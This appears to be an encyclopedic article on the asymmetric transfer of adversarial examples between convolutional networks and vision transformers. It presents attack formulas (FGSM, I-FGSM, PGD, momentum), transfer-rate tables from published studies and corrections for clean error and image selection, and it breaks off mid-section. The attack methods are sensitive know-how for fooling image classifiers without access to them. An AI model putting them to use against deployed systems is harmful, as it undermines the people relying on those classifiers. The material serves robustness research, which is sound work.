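# The asymmetric transfer of adversarial examples between convolutional networks and vision transformers

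## Adversarial examples, transfer, and the two kinds of network

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, an image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list, might label a photograph correctly as a washing machine but choose a different label after a change that a person can barely see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that images altered to fool one network often fooled another, even one that had a different number of layers or had learned from different pictures. Researchers call this transfer. It allows an attacker to fool a model without seeing its inner workings, by computing the alteration on another model.

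Adversarial examples transfer unevenly, and one of the clearest divides is between two families of image classifier: convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision through the 2010s, and vision transformers, which arrived in 2020. Examples made on a network from one family usually fool networks from the other much less often than they fool networks from the same family. In August 2026, Wang, Gao and Xu reported a typical case in *Season*. A standard attack computed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled the larger ResNet-101 90.4% of the time and a vision transformer 29.3% of the time. Attacks computed on transformers usually fool convolutional networks at a different rate than attacks computed on convolutional networks fool transformers.

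### What the perturbation budget limits

To a computer, a colour photograph 224 pixels high and 224 wide is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. An attack may shift every one of them, but none by more than the perturbation budget, ε:

$$\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the original image, x^adv is the altered one, and the left-hand side is the largest change to any single value. With a budget of 16, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116.

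Without a limit, the task would be trivial, since the attacker could substitute a different picture. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried limits from 2 to 128 and then kept to 16 or less, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Sixteen is still the usual limit for ImageNet, the collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories used in most of this research. Many papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, which makes the same limit 16/255, or roughly 0.06.

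Random changes of this size do very little. In a test by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise made handwritten digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why adversarial examples exist. If a model computes a weighted sum of its n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m, then changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by εmn. The perturbation budget keeps ε small, but n is so large that the small changes add up to a large one. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough for the same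 method to work.

### Source and target

A network's loss measures how badly it has done on the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which a small change to each of the 150,528 values would increase the loss.

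Computing that gradient requires the model's weights. The attacker therefore computes it on a source model, whose weights they have, and submits the resulting image to a target model they cannot inspect. (Many papers call these the "surrogate" and "victim" models.) In the strict version of this setup, described in *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), the attacker sends the target no queries while making the example. This distinguishes transfer from attacks that query the target repeatedly and use its outputs to refine the image.

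A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label. The attacks below are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success.

### The basic attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step and spends the whole budget on it:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

J is the loss and y is the correct label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε.

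Kurakin and colleagues broke the single step into many small ones. They called the result the basic iterative method (BIM); most later papers call it I-FGSM. It adds a fresh look at the gradient after each step:

$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\}$$

The step size is α, and Clip moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. At a budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of size 1, so without clipping a value could have changed by as much as 20. Other authors set α to ε divided by the number of steps, which keeps the image within the budget automatically.

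Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard, uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget instead of the original image. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD needs clipping because of this random start. The two methods are otherwise nearly identical, and some papers give the PGD formula without mentioning the random start.

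The momentum method, MI-FGSM or MIM, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It adds a running memory of earlier gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The memory g starts at zero. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and with μ = 0 the method is the same as I-FGSM. Dividing each gradient by its total size keeps one unusually large gradient from outweighing the others. If a pixel's gradient keeps switching between up and down, I-FGSM moves the pixel back and forth without progress, while MI-FGSM moves it in whichever direction has prevailed so far.

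These differences affect transfer considerably. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks the attacks under the now common protocol, with a budget of 16/255 and, for the iterative attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255. With ResNet-50 as the source, each model misclassified the following percentages of altered images.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (the source itself) | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (vision transformer) |
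|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |

I-FGSM almost never fails on the source model, yet it transfers worse than the cruder one-step attack, FGSM. Dong and colleagues observed this nine years earlier and explained it by analogy with training. FGSM treats the loss as rising linearly across the whole budget, which is often false, so it "underfits" the source model. I-FGSM climbs greedily to a nearby peak in the loss that may exist only in that model, so it "overfits". Momentum carries the image past many of those peaks.

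All of these count as plain attacks because they follow the source model's gradient and use at most momentum to help transfer. Strengthened attacks add steps, such as varying the image before computing each gradient or changing how gradients flow back through the network.

### The transfer rate and how to read a table of rates

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on one model that another model misclassifies. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, define it for a source i and a target j over m images:

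$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\,C_j(A_i(x_k,y_k)) \neq y_k\,\right]$$

A_i(x_k, y_k) is the adversarial example that the attack makes from image k using model i, and C_j is the label that model j gives it. The bracket equals 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Mahmood and colleagues took 1,000 images for each pair of models, using only images that both models classified correctly before the attack. Without this condition, the target's mistakes on unaltered images, called its clean error, would count as successful attacks. One of their vision transformers misclassified 19.7% of unaltered ImageNet images, so an attack that changed nothing would have scored 19.7% against it. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) also counts only images that the target originally classifies correctly.

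Papers usually present the rates as a grid, with a row for each source and a column for each target. The cell in row A and column B shows how well examples made on model A fool model B. The diagonal shows the rates for attacks on the source itself, or on a separately trained copy of it.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Mahmood and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on BiT, a large convolutional network, fooled the transformer ViT-L/16 5.7% of the time, while examples made on ViT-L/16 fooled BiT 42.5% of the time. Readers can easily confuse the rows and columns of these results, which reverses the finding. One sentence in the paper describes the axes the wrong way round, but the caption and the figures discussed in the text both indicate that rows are the source networks, on which the examples were made. Awad and colleagues put source networks on the horizontal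 axis of their heat map and plot the target's accuracy, so low numbers there mean strong transfer.

### How the two families process an image

A convolutional network processes an image with small filters. Each filter is a grid of weights, often three pixels by three, that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The weights are the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner also responds to one in the bottom right. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's output. Since each of those outputs already depends on a patch of the image, the region that affects each unit widens with depth. In most designs, the grid of outputs also shrinks with depth while the number of filters grows. ResNet, VGG, Inception and BiT are all convolutional networks.

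*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer that first cuts an image into squares. A 224 by 224 image cut into squares 16 pixels wide gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 squares. The network turns each square into a vector, called a patch token, and adds information about the square's position. In self-attention, each token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens, with weights that the network computes from the image. A token from one corner can therefore use information from the opposite corner in the first layer, which a small convolutional filter cannot do. Self-attention alternates with a small network that processes each token separately. An extra token, which corresponds to no square, gathers information that the final layer uses to choose a label. The name ViT-B/16 means a vision transformer of "base" size, with 12 layers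 and 16-pixel squares.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that every layer of a convolutional network is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from its training images.

Some networks fit neither description. MLP-Mixer, presented in *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021), also works on patch tokens but mixes them with fully connected layers, without convolution or attention. Hybrids combine convolutional layers with self-attention blocks. One hybrid tested in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) feeds the output of a ResNet-50 into a transformer.

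### Two findings that are easy to run together

The cross-family gap is the drop in transfer rate when source and target belong to different families. The directional asymmetry is the difference between the convolutional-to-transformer rate and the transformer-to-convolutional rate. Papers often report both from the same grid, but either can occur without the other. In this invented example there is a large gap and no asymmetry:

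| Source ↓ / Target → | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 80% | 30% |
| Vision transformer | 30% | 80% |

The transfer rate is 50 points lower between families than within a family, in both directions. If the lower left cell were 50% and the other cells stayed the same, transfer between families would still be lower than transfer within them, but the two directions would differ by 20 points.

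A little algebra shows why the two need separate explanations. Suppose that each rate is the sum of how strong the source is at producing transferable examples, s, and how easy the target is to fool, v, less a fixed penalty d when the families differ. With C for convolutional and T for transformer, the asymmetry is

$$t_{C,T} - t_{T,C} = (s_C - s_T) + (v_T - v_C)$$

and d has dropped out. The average gap, (t_{C,C} + t_{T,T} − t_{C,T} − t_{T,C})/2, equals d, and there s and v drop out. Real rates do not add up this neatly, if only because they stop at 100%. Still, "the two families respond to different things in an image" is, on its own, an account of d. It applies equally in both directions. An explanation of the asymmetry has to name something lopsided, such as transformers being harder to fool with anyone's examples, or being better sources.

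Transfer can be asymmetric even when neither model is a transformer. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made on a small network with two hidden layers fooled a linear classifier 28.9% of the time, while examples made on the linear classifier fooled the network 2% of the time. Part of the difference arose because the linear classifier was also less accurate on unaltered digits. Using MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues measured a success rate of 65.6% from Inception v4 to Inception v3 and 48.8% in the other direction, and both networks are convolutional. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, also found asymmetric rates among convolutional networks, though the rates for its transformer pairs were all between 91.1% and 93.4%. A difference of 15 or 20 points between a ResNet and a vision transformer is therefore weak evidence about architecture until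 someone has compared it with the differences among convolutional networks and among transformers.

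## Transfer rates measured in both directions

In 2021, within about a year of the first vision transformers, four research groups tested how well adversarial examples transfer between convolutional networks and transformers in both directions. On ImageNet, all four found that examples transferred less well from convolutional networks to transformers than in the other direction. The experiments used different attacks, image selections and networks, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

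### Two grids and a set of heat maps

Mahmood and colleagues tested three vision transformers, two conventional ResNets and two BiT networks on ImageNet. BiT networks are ResNets that, like the transformers, were pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs. For each source-target pair, they ran FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack with a budget of 0.062, just under 16/255, and kept the highest of the three transfer rates. The table gives these rates, in percent, in both directions between each convolutional network and each transformer.

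| Convolutional network | To ViT-B/16 | From ViT-B/16 | To ViT-L/16 | From ViT-L/16 | To ViT-L/16 (512) | From ViT-L/16 (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 44.0 | 18.8 | 43.7 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 40.1 | 22.1 | 40.8 | 26.6 | 23.2 |
| BiT-50 | 9.8 | 40.8 | 8.4 | 40.0 | 11.8 | 34.3 |
| BiT-152 | 8.2 | 27.4 | 7.6 | 26.9 | 13.5 | 26.3 |

The model marked 512 takes images 512 pixels wide instead of 224.

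Examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 23.8% of the time, and examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time. Both rates are far below the 86.7% at which ResNet-50 examples fooled ResNet-152. The rates between BiT-50 and ViT-L/16 were further apart, at 8.4% and 40.0%.

The transformer was the better source in eleven of the grid's twelve pairings of a convolutional network with a transformer. The transfer rate averaged 16.8% from convolutional network to transformer and 34.7% the other way. The exception was ResNet-152 paired with the 512-pixel ViT-L/16, where the rate was 26.6% from ResNet-152 to the transformer and 23.2% the other way. That reversal may be noise, because with 1,000 images per pair, chance can shift a rate of about 25% by a point or two. The attacks also worked on the networks that produced the examples, and the momentum attack cut the accuracy of all seven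 models to zero when it used their own gradients.

Some of the asymmetry is unrelated to transformers. Adversarial examples from ResNet-152 fooled BiT-50 54.1% of the time, while those from BiT-50 fooled ResNet-152 18.7% of the time. Both are convolutional networks, yet this 35-point gap is larger than the gap between any convolutional network and transformer in the grid. Examples from the BiT networks transferred poorly to every other model, including the other BiT, with no rate above 28%. Examples from the ResNets fooled BiT-152 24.4% and 26.8% of the time, about as often as they fooled the transformers.

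The pairings with ResNets are therefore better evidence about the two families. Adversarial examples made on each ResNet fooled the other almost 90% of the time and BiT-50 more than half the time, so the ResNets were not weak sources in general. Yet their examples fooled the two 224-pixel transformers 14 to 25 percentage points less often than the transformers' examples fooled them.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) used a single attack, I-FGSM, with seven steps and a budget of 16. The images came from a set compiled for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with the same categories as ImageNet. Two of the four ResNets, marked SWSL below, were first trained on nearly a billion photographs labelled with hashtags. Each row gives the transfer rate from one network to a transformer and the rate in the opposite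 direction.

| Convolutional network | To ViT-B/16 | From ViT-B/16 | To ViT-L/16 | From ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.2 | 40.9 | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7 | 31.7 | 13.6 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-18 (SWSL) | 16.2 | 32.0 | 13.6 | 30.4 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 15.3 | 20.5 | 13.5 | 22.2 |

In all eight mixed pairings, adversarial examples transfer better from the transformer to the convolutional network than in the other direction, by an average of 16 points. In this grid, these gaps are more clearly distinguishable from the gaps within a family. Transfer rates in the two directions differ by at most 13 points for any pair of ResNets and by 6 for the two transformers, but by more than 13 for six of the eight mixed pairings.

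The rates include the target's clean error, which was 10.7% for ViT-L/16, so the 13.6% rate from ResNet-50 to ViT-L/16 indicates almost no effect. The difference between directions also varies with the convolutional network. It is 26 points for ResNet-18 with ViT-L/16 but only 5 for the SWSL ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16. Benz and colleagues warned that with publicly available models it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of architecture from the effects of other differences.

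Shao and colleagues tested more models and more budgets with a cruder attack. They used FGSM because earlier work had found that one-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones, and they plotted the target's error rate as a heat map for each of several budgets up to 0.1, or about 25 out of 255. Examples made on the three plain vision transformers transferred widely, and the convolutional networks were easy to fool. Examples made on convolutional networks transferred poorly to transformers. At large budgets, examples made on transformers could be even stronger than those made on convolutional networks.

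### Better sources or harder targets

Transfer rates alone do not show whether transformers are better sources, harder targets or both, but other experiments from the same year help to distinguish these possibilities.

Attacking a target without a source model helps measure how hard the target is to fool. Benz and colleagues did this with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's predicted label. The attack keeps shrinking a change to the image for as long as the model still gets the label wrong. On 100 images, the remaining changes had an L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes) of 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 7.41 for ViT-L/16, against 1.74 for ResNet-50 and 1.47 for ResNet-18. Successful runs of a second attack, which estimates the gradient from repeated queries, took an average of 1,307 queries against ViT-B/16 and 743 against ResNet-50.

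Transformers also withstand direct attacks better when the budget is tiny. With a budget of 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, Shao and colleagues found that PGD left ViT-S/16 with 55.4% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 28.2%. At ten times that budget, both were at or below 1%. Transformers therefore take a larger change to fool, but this advantage disappears under a direct attack at 16/255. It could still matter for transferred examples, which use the same budget much less efficiently.

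To compare the strength of different sources, it is useful to test them on the same targets, as Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) did in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*. They ran the momentum attack for ten steps with a budget of 16 on 5,000 ImageNet images, five per category, all of which ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer had classified correctly. The sources included two convolutional networks, VGG19 and the much smaller MNASNet, and three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer designed to train on ImageNet alone. The targets were four convolutional networks and five transformers. The table gives the percentage of images whose predicted label changed.

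| Source | ResNet-152 | Average of four convolutional targets | ViT-L | Average of five transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 47.0 | 48.6 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| MNASNet | 54.3 | 52.1 | 18.9 | 38.5 |
| DeiT-B | 44.7 | 45.4 | 57.5 | 65.4 |

No model in the experiment is both a source and a target, so the experiment does not measure any pair in both directions. The contrast between 12.8% from VGG19 to ViT-L and 44.7% from DeiT-B to ResNet-152 exaggerates the asymmetry, because ViT-L was the hardest of the nine targets for VGG19. The averages, 27.3% and 45.4%, are a fairer comparison.

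Because the sources share their targets, the simple sum introduced earlier (source strength s, plus target vulnerability v, less a penalty d for crossing between families) can be solved for two of its parts. Target vulnerability cancels when one source is subtracted from another. For DeiT-B minus VGG19 this leaves

$$(s_T - s_C) - d = 45.4 - 48.6 = -3.2 \quad\text{on convolutional targets}$$

$$(s_T - s_C) + d = 65.4 - 27.3 = 38.1 \quad\text{on transformer targets}$$

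DeiT-B's advantage as a source is about 17 points, which is half the sum of the two lines. The penalty for transferring between families is about 21 points, which is half the difference. With MNASNet in place of VGG19, the advantage is about 10 points and the penalty about 17.

This calculation is rough because it assumes that VGG19 resembles the other convolutional networks as closely as DeiT-B resembles the other transformers. DeiT-B has nearly the same design as two of its five transformer targets, while VGG19 and ResNet-152 are quite different, so the calculation probably overstates DeiT-B's strength as a source. VGG19 and MNASNet may also be unrepresentative of convolutional sources. Still, DeiT-B almost matched VGG19 on convolutional targets, which would be odd if transformers were harder targets but no better as sources.

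One transformer in the experiment, T2T-7, was easy to fool. It is a small model that repeatedly merges neighbouring patches before its main transformer layers. Adversarial examples made on MNASNet changed its label 60.0% of the time. Those made on VGG19 did so 47.7% of the time, slightly more often than they changed ResNet-152's label.

### Do transformer examples transfer well or poorly?

Two papers appear to contradict each other directly. Shao and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples made on vision transformers transfer to convolutional networks better than the reverse. Naseer and colleagues start from the observation that such examples transfer very poorly, and they even cite Shao and colleagues for this finding.

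The measurements are compatible because the two groups made different comparisons. Shao and colleagues compared the two cross-family directions. Naseer and colleagues asked whether a transformer is as good a source as its size and accuracy would suggest, and found that it was worse. Adversarial examples from DeiT-B, which has 86 million parameters, fooled ResNet-152 slightly less often than those from VGG19. Larger size did not help either. Examples from DeiT-T, which has 5 million parameters, fooled ResNet-152 45.6% of the time, against 44.7% for DeiT-B. The gap was wider on ViT-L, at 63.8% for DeiT-T against 57.5% for DeiT-B.

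In the grid from Mahmood and colleagues, examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, nearly twice the 23.8% rate in the opposite direction. Examples made on ResNet-152 fooled ResNet-50 89.4% of the time, about twice as often as those made on ViT-B/16. Mahmood and colleagues were looking for pairs of models that do not share weaknesses, and they described transfer between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 as low in both directions.

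The cause of the shortfall is still disputed. Naseer and colleagues blamed the usual attack, which uses only the transformer's final output, and built a stronger one to support their explanation. If they are right, plain attacks understate how good a source a transformer can be, and the true asymmetry in source strength is larger than it appears in these tables.

### A reversal on CIFAR-100

Mahmood and colleagues found that the asymmetry ran in the same direction on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, but reversed on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with a hundred classes. Both CIFAR experiments used a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and replaced the ImageNet ResNets with two small ones, ResNet-56 and ResNet-164.

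| Transformer | CIFAR-10: from ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10: to ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100: from ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100: to ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 6.6 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 14.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 | 9.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 15.3 | 9.9 |

The asymmetry also reversed between ResNet-164 and all three transformers, most strongly with ViT-B/16. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-164 fooled ViT-B/16 24.5% of the time, while those made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-164 7.5% of the time. All six pairs reversed, some by more than 10 percentage points, which is too consistent a result to attribute to chance.

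These results do not extend to the BiT networks. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/16 fooled BiT-50 47.6% of the time and BiT-50 fooled ViT-L/16 15.5% of the time, much as on the other datasets. The unusual results seem to be due to the two small ResNets, which no transformer, hybrid or BiT network fooled more than 14.9% of the time on CIFAR-100. Even BiT-50, which is also convolutional, fooled ResNet-56 only 4.9% of the time, while ResNet-56 fooled BiT-50 31.4% of the time.

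The selection of images may have contributed. Each test used only images that both models classified correctly. A small ResNet probably classifies fewer images correctly when there are a hundred classes, so the remaining images would be easier for it to classify. That is a guess, and it would not explain why the small ResNets also became better sources.

The CIFAR-100 photographs alone cannot explain the result, because Li, Domico and colleagues (2023) found the usual direction on the same dataset in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*. They gave six ImageNet-trained networks new final layers for the CIFAR-100 labels and left all other weights unchanged. The networks were ResNet-50, ResNet-152, one ViT and three models that they classed as hybrids. They enlarged every image to 224 pixels, kept only those that all six networks classified correctly, and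 ran PGD for ten steps with a budget of 4/255. At 8/255, many transfer rates reached 100%, which would have hidden any difference between models.

Each model has two scores. The first is the square root of the sum of its squared transfer rates to the five other models. The second is calculated the same way, using the transfer rates from the five other models to it. After rescaling, the CIFAR-100 scores were as follows.

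| Model | Score as source | Score as target |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Three hybrids (average) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Two ResNets (average) | 0.59 | 0.96 |

A high score as target means that the model is easy to fool. The scores are not pure cross-family rates, because each ResNet had the other ResNet among its five partners, while the ViT had no second ViT. Having a partner from the same family should have raised the ResNets' scores both as source and as target. Their low scores as sources are therefore stronger evidence that their adversarial examples transfer poorly, while their high scores as targets are somewhat weaker evidence that they are easy to fool.

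Li and colleagues saw an equally clear pattern on CIFAR-10 and a much fainter one on STL-10, a ten-class dataset drawn from ImageNet. Only the models' final layer differed between datasets, so the three results test the same six sets of learned features and are not independent trials of the architectures. The asymmetry still shrank considerably on STL-10. Li and colleagues nevertheless concluded that transfer depends little on the dataset, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

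### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly measure transfer to promote a new attack, and use plain attacks as baselines. Where they report both directions, transfer is still lower from convolutional networks to transformers. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) compared several gradient-based attacks between Inception-v3, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, and every attack had a significantly lower success rate from Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 than in the opposite direction. The success rate of plain attacks from convolutional networks to transformers has not risen either. The momentum attack reached 14.5% in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which is similar to the figures from 2021.

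In their December 2025 experiments, Awad and colleagues also tested transfer in both directions, but the design makes the asymmetry hard to interpret. They used a strengthened attack, momentum integrated gradients, which at each step averages the gradient over a series of copies of the image, ranging from black to full brightness. They ran it with a perturbation budget of 16 on 2,000 ImageNet images, two from each category.

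Awad and colleagues also used small networks as sources and mostly larger ones as targets, to test whether attacks transfer from small to large. The only transformer source was ViT-Tiny/16, with under 6 million parameters, and the only transformer target was ViT-Base/16, with about 87 million. A difference between the two directions could therefore come from network size as well as network family. The experiment can still compare sources that were trained differently, which was its purpose. In both cross-family directions, networks trained on adversarial examples were better sources than those that were not.

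*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, an April 2026 study of medical-image classifiers, measured transfer only within each family, so its figures are not evidence about the cross-family gap. It tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on tissue slides, skin lesions, eye scans and chest X-rays, using seven attacks and five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Adversarial examples transferred between the convolutional networks 72.0% to 82.4% of the time, less often than between the transformers.

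Even the within-family rates may be unreliable. Raising the budget sixteenfold increased the average transfer rate among convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%, whereas a real attack should gain much more. The networks were trained on ImageNet and not fine-tuned on medical images, and the paper doesn't report their accuracy on unaltered images. A classifier guessing at random among seven kinds of skin lesion would be wrong 86% of the time without any attack. Errors that the networks would make anyway may therefore account for much of the reported success, and for much of the difference between convolutional networks.

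## How much depends on measurement and training

The models in these experiments differ in much more than architecture. Benz and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 with about 86 million parameters, which was trained first on ImageNet-21k, a dataset roughly ten times the size of ImageNet, and then on ImageNet. Their plain ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and was trained only on ImageNet. Developers also usually train transformers for longer, on more heavily altered images, and with a different optimizer (the rule that updates the weights). Any of these differences could make a model a better source of adversarial examples or a harder target. Some reported rates also include mistakes that no attack caused, which are the easiest of these factors to remove.

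### Removing the target's own mistakes

The transfer rates from Benz and colleagues include the target's clean error. Let e be that error and r the reported rate. Assume that images misclassified at the start stay misclassified. If the attack fools the target on a share c of the remaining images, then

$$r = e + (1-e)\,c \qquad\text{and so}\qquad c = \frac{r-e}{1-e}$$

On the images used for the transfer test, ViT-B/16 was 90.7% accurate and ResNet-50 was 93.0% accurate, so their clean errors were 9.3% and 7.0%. The corrected rates are

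$$\text{ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16:}\quad \frac{17.7-9.3}{100-9.3} = \frac{8.4}{90.7} \approx 9.3\%$$

$$\text{ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50:}\quad \frac{31.7-7.0}{100-7.0} = \frac{24.7}{93.0} \approx 26.6\%$$

The difference between the two directions of transfer grows from 14.0 to 17.3 points. More than half of the apparent success of ResNet-50's adversarial examples against the transformer came from images that the transformer misclassifies even without an attack.

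The same correction changes the gap for the other pairs by different amounts. The table shows how many points higher the transformer-to-convolutional transfer rate is than the reverse, before and after correction.

| Convolutional network | ViT-B/16, reported | ViT-B/16, corrected | ViT-L/16, reported | ViT-L/16, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.7 | 19.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.0 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 22.5 |
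| ResNet-18 (SWSL) | 15.8 | 17.2 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 5.2 | 10.8 | 8.7 | 16.1 |

The average asymmetry rises from 15.8 to 18.5 points. It shrinks only for the plain ResNet-18, which looked easier to fool than it was because it misclassified 16.3% of the unaltered images. The asymmetry also varies less between pairs, so errors on unaltered images explain some of the variation between convolutional networks.

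The formula's assumption is reasonable, because an attack that raises the loss on the correct label should rarely restore that label. If it sometimes does, the true rate is higher than the corrected one. In the least favourable case, the attack would have restored the correct label on every image that ViT-B/16 had misclassified and on none that ResNet-50 had misclassified. The rates would then be 19.5% and 26.6%, still 7 points apart in the same direction.

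The clean error has to be measured on the same images as the transfer rate. ViT-B/16 misclassifies 18.6% of the full ImageNet validation set, more than the 17.7% reported for the attack, so using that error would make the corrected rate negative.

### Which images the attack starts from

Many researchers avoid the correction by keeping only images that the models classify correctly, as Mahmood and colleagues did for each pair. This removes the clean error, but it also changes what the rate measures, because the remaining images are easier than average and may differ from one pair of models to the next.

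In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of images matters. They used five convolutional networks and two transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L, and kept the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that all seven classified correctly. These made up only 38% of the set, partly because some of the networks, such as AlexNet, were old and fairly inaccurate. They ran PGD for up to 50 steps with a perturbation budget of about 38 out of 255, more than twice the usual limit. They optimized each attack toward a random wrong label on the source model, but counted any wrong label on the target model as transfer.

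They then drew 1,000 images at random 10,000 times and recorded the transfer rate from ViT-B to ViT-L for each draw. The rate ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%, with an average of 44.7%. This 12.5-point range is about what ordinary sampling error predicts, because a rate near 45% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the most extreme of 10,000 draws should fall about four standard errors from the average. A single experiment would usually land within 3 points of the average. Random choice of images therefore cannot produce an asymmetry of 15 or 20 points, especially when both directions use the same images.

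Choosing images by difficulty has a much larger effect. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked the images by the ratio of the second-highest predicted probability to the highest, which is close to 1 when a model is nearly undecided. With the same two models and the same attack, the average transfer rate was 27.5% for the tenth of images with the lowest ratios and 72.8% for the tenth with the highest.

Rates from papers with different filters are therefore hard to compare. The filter can also affect the asymmetry within one paper, because an image that is easy for one model may be borderline for the other. The model with clearer predictions on the chosen images will look harder to fool, which makes it more plausible that image selection contributed to the reversal on CIFAR-100.

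### Pretraining data, size and resolution

Ozbulak and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made on one transformer easily fooled the other, while those made on convolutional networks rarely fooled either. They suspected that this was partly because both transformers had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k. If so, part of the gap between the two families would be due to training data rather than architecture.

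More pretraining data does not change the asymmetry in a consistent direction. The two kinds of ResNet that Benz and colleagues tested give partial evidence that it shrinks the asymmetry. After the clean-error correction, examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled the plain ResNet-50 26.6% of the time and the more heavily pretrained SWSL version 17.4% of the time. The rates in the opposite direction were 9.3% and 6.6%. The extra pretraining cut the asymmetry by more than a third, mainly by making ResNet-50 a harder target. The BiT networks in the grid from Mahmood and colleagues, which were also pretrained at large scale, suggest the opposite. BiT-50 showed a larger asymmetry with ViT-B/16 than the plain ResNet-50 did (31 points against 20), because BiT-50's examples transferred so poorly.

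Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, came closer to a controlled test by comparing models trained on the same data. They paired four vision transformers with four ResNets and compared each pair at three levels of pretraining: ImageNet alone, ImageNet-21k, and JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images. They used PGD to attack one model on 1,000 images and measured how far the other model's accuracy fell on the altered images.

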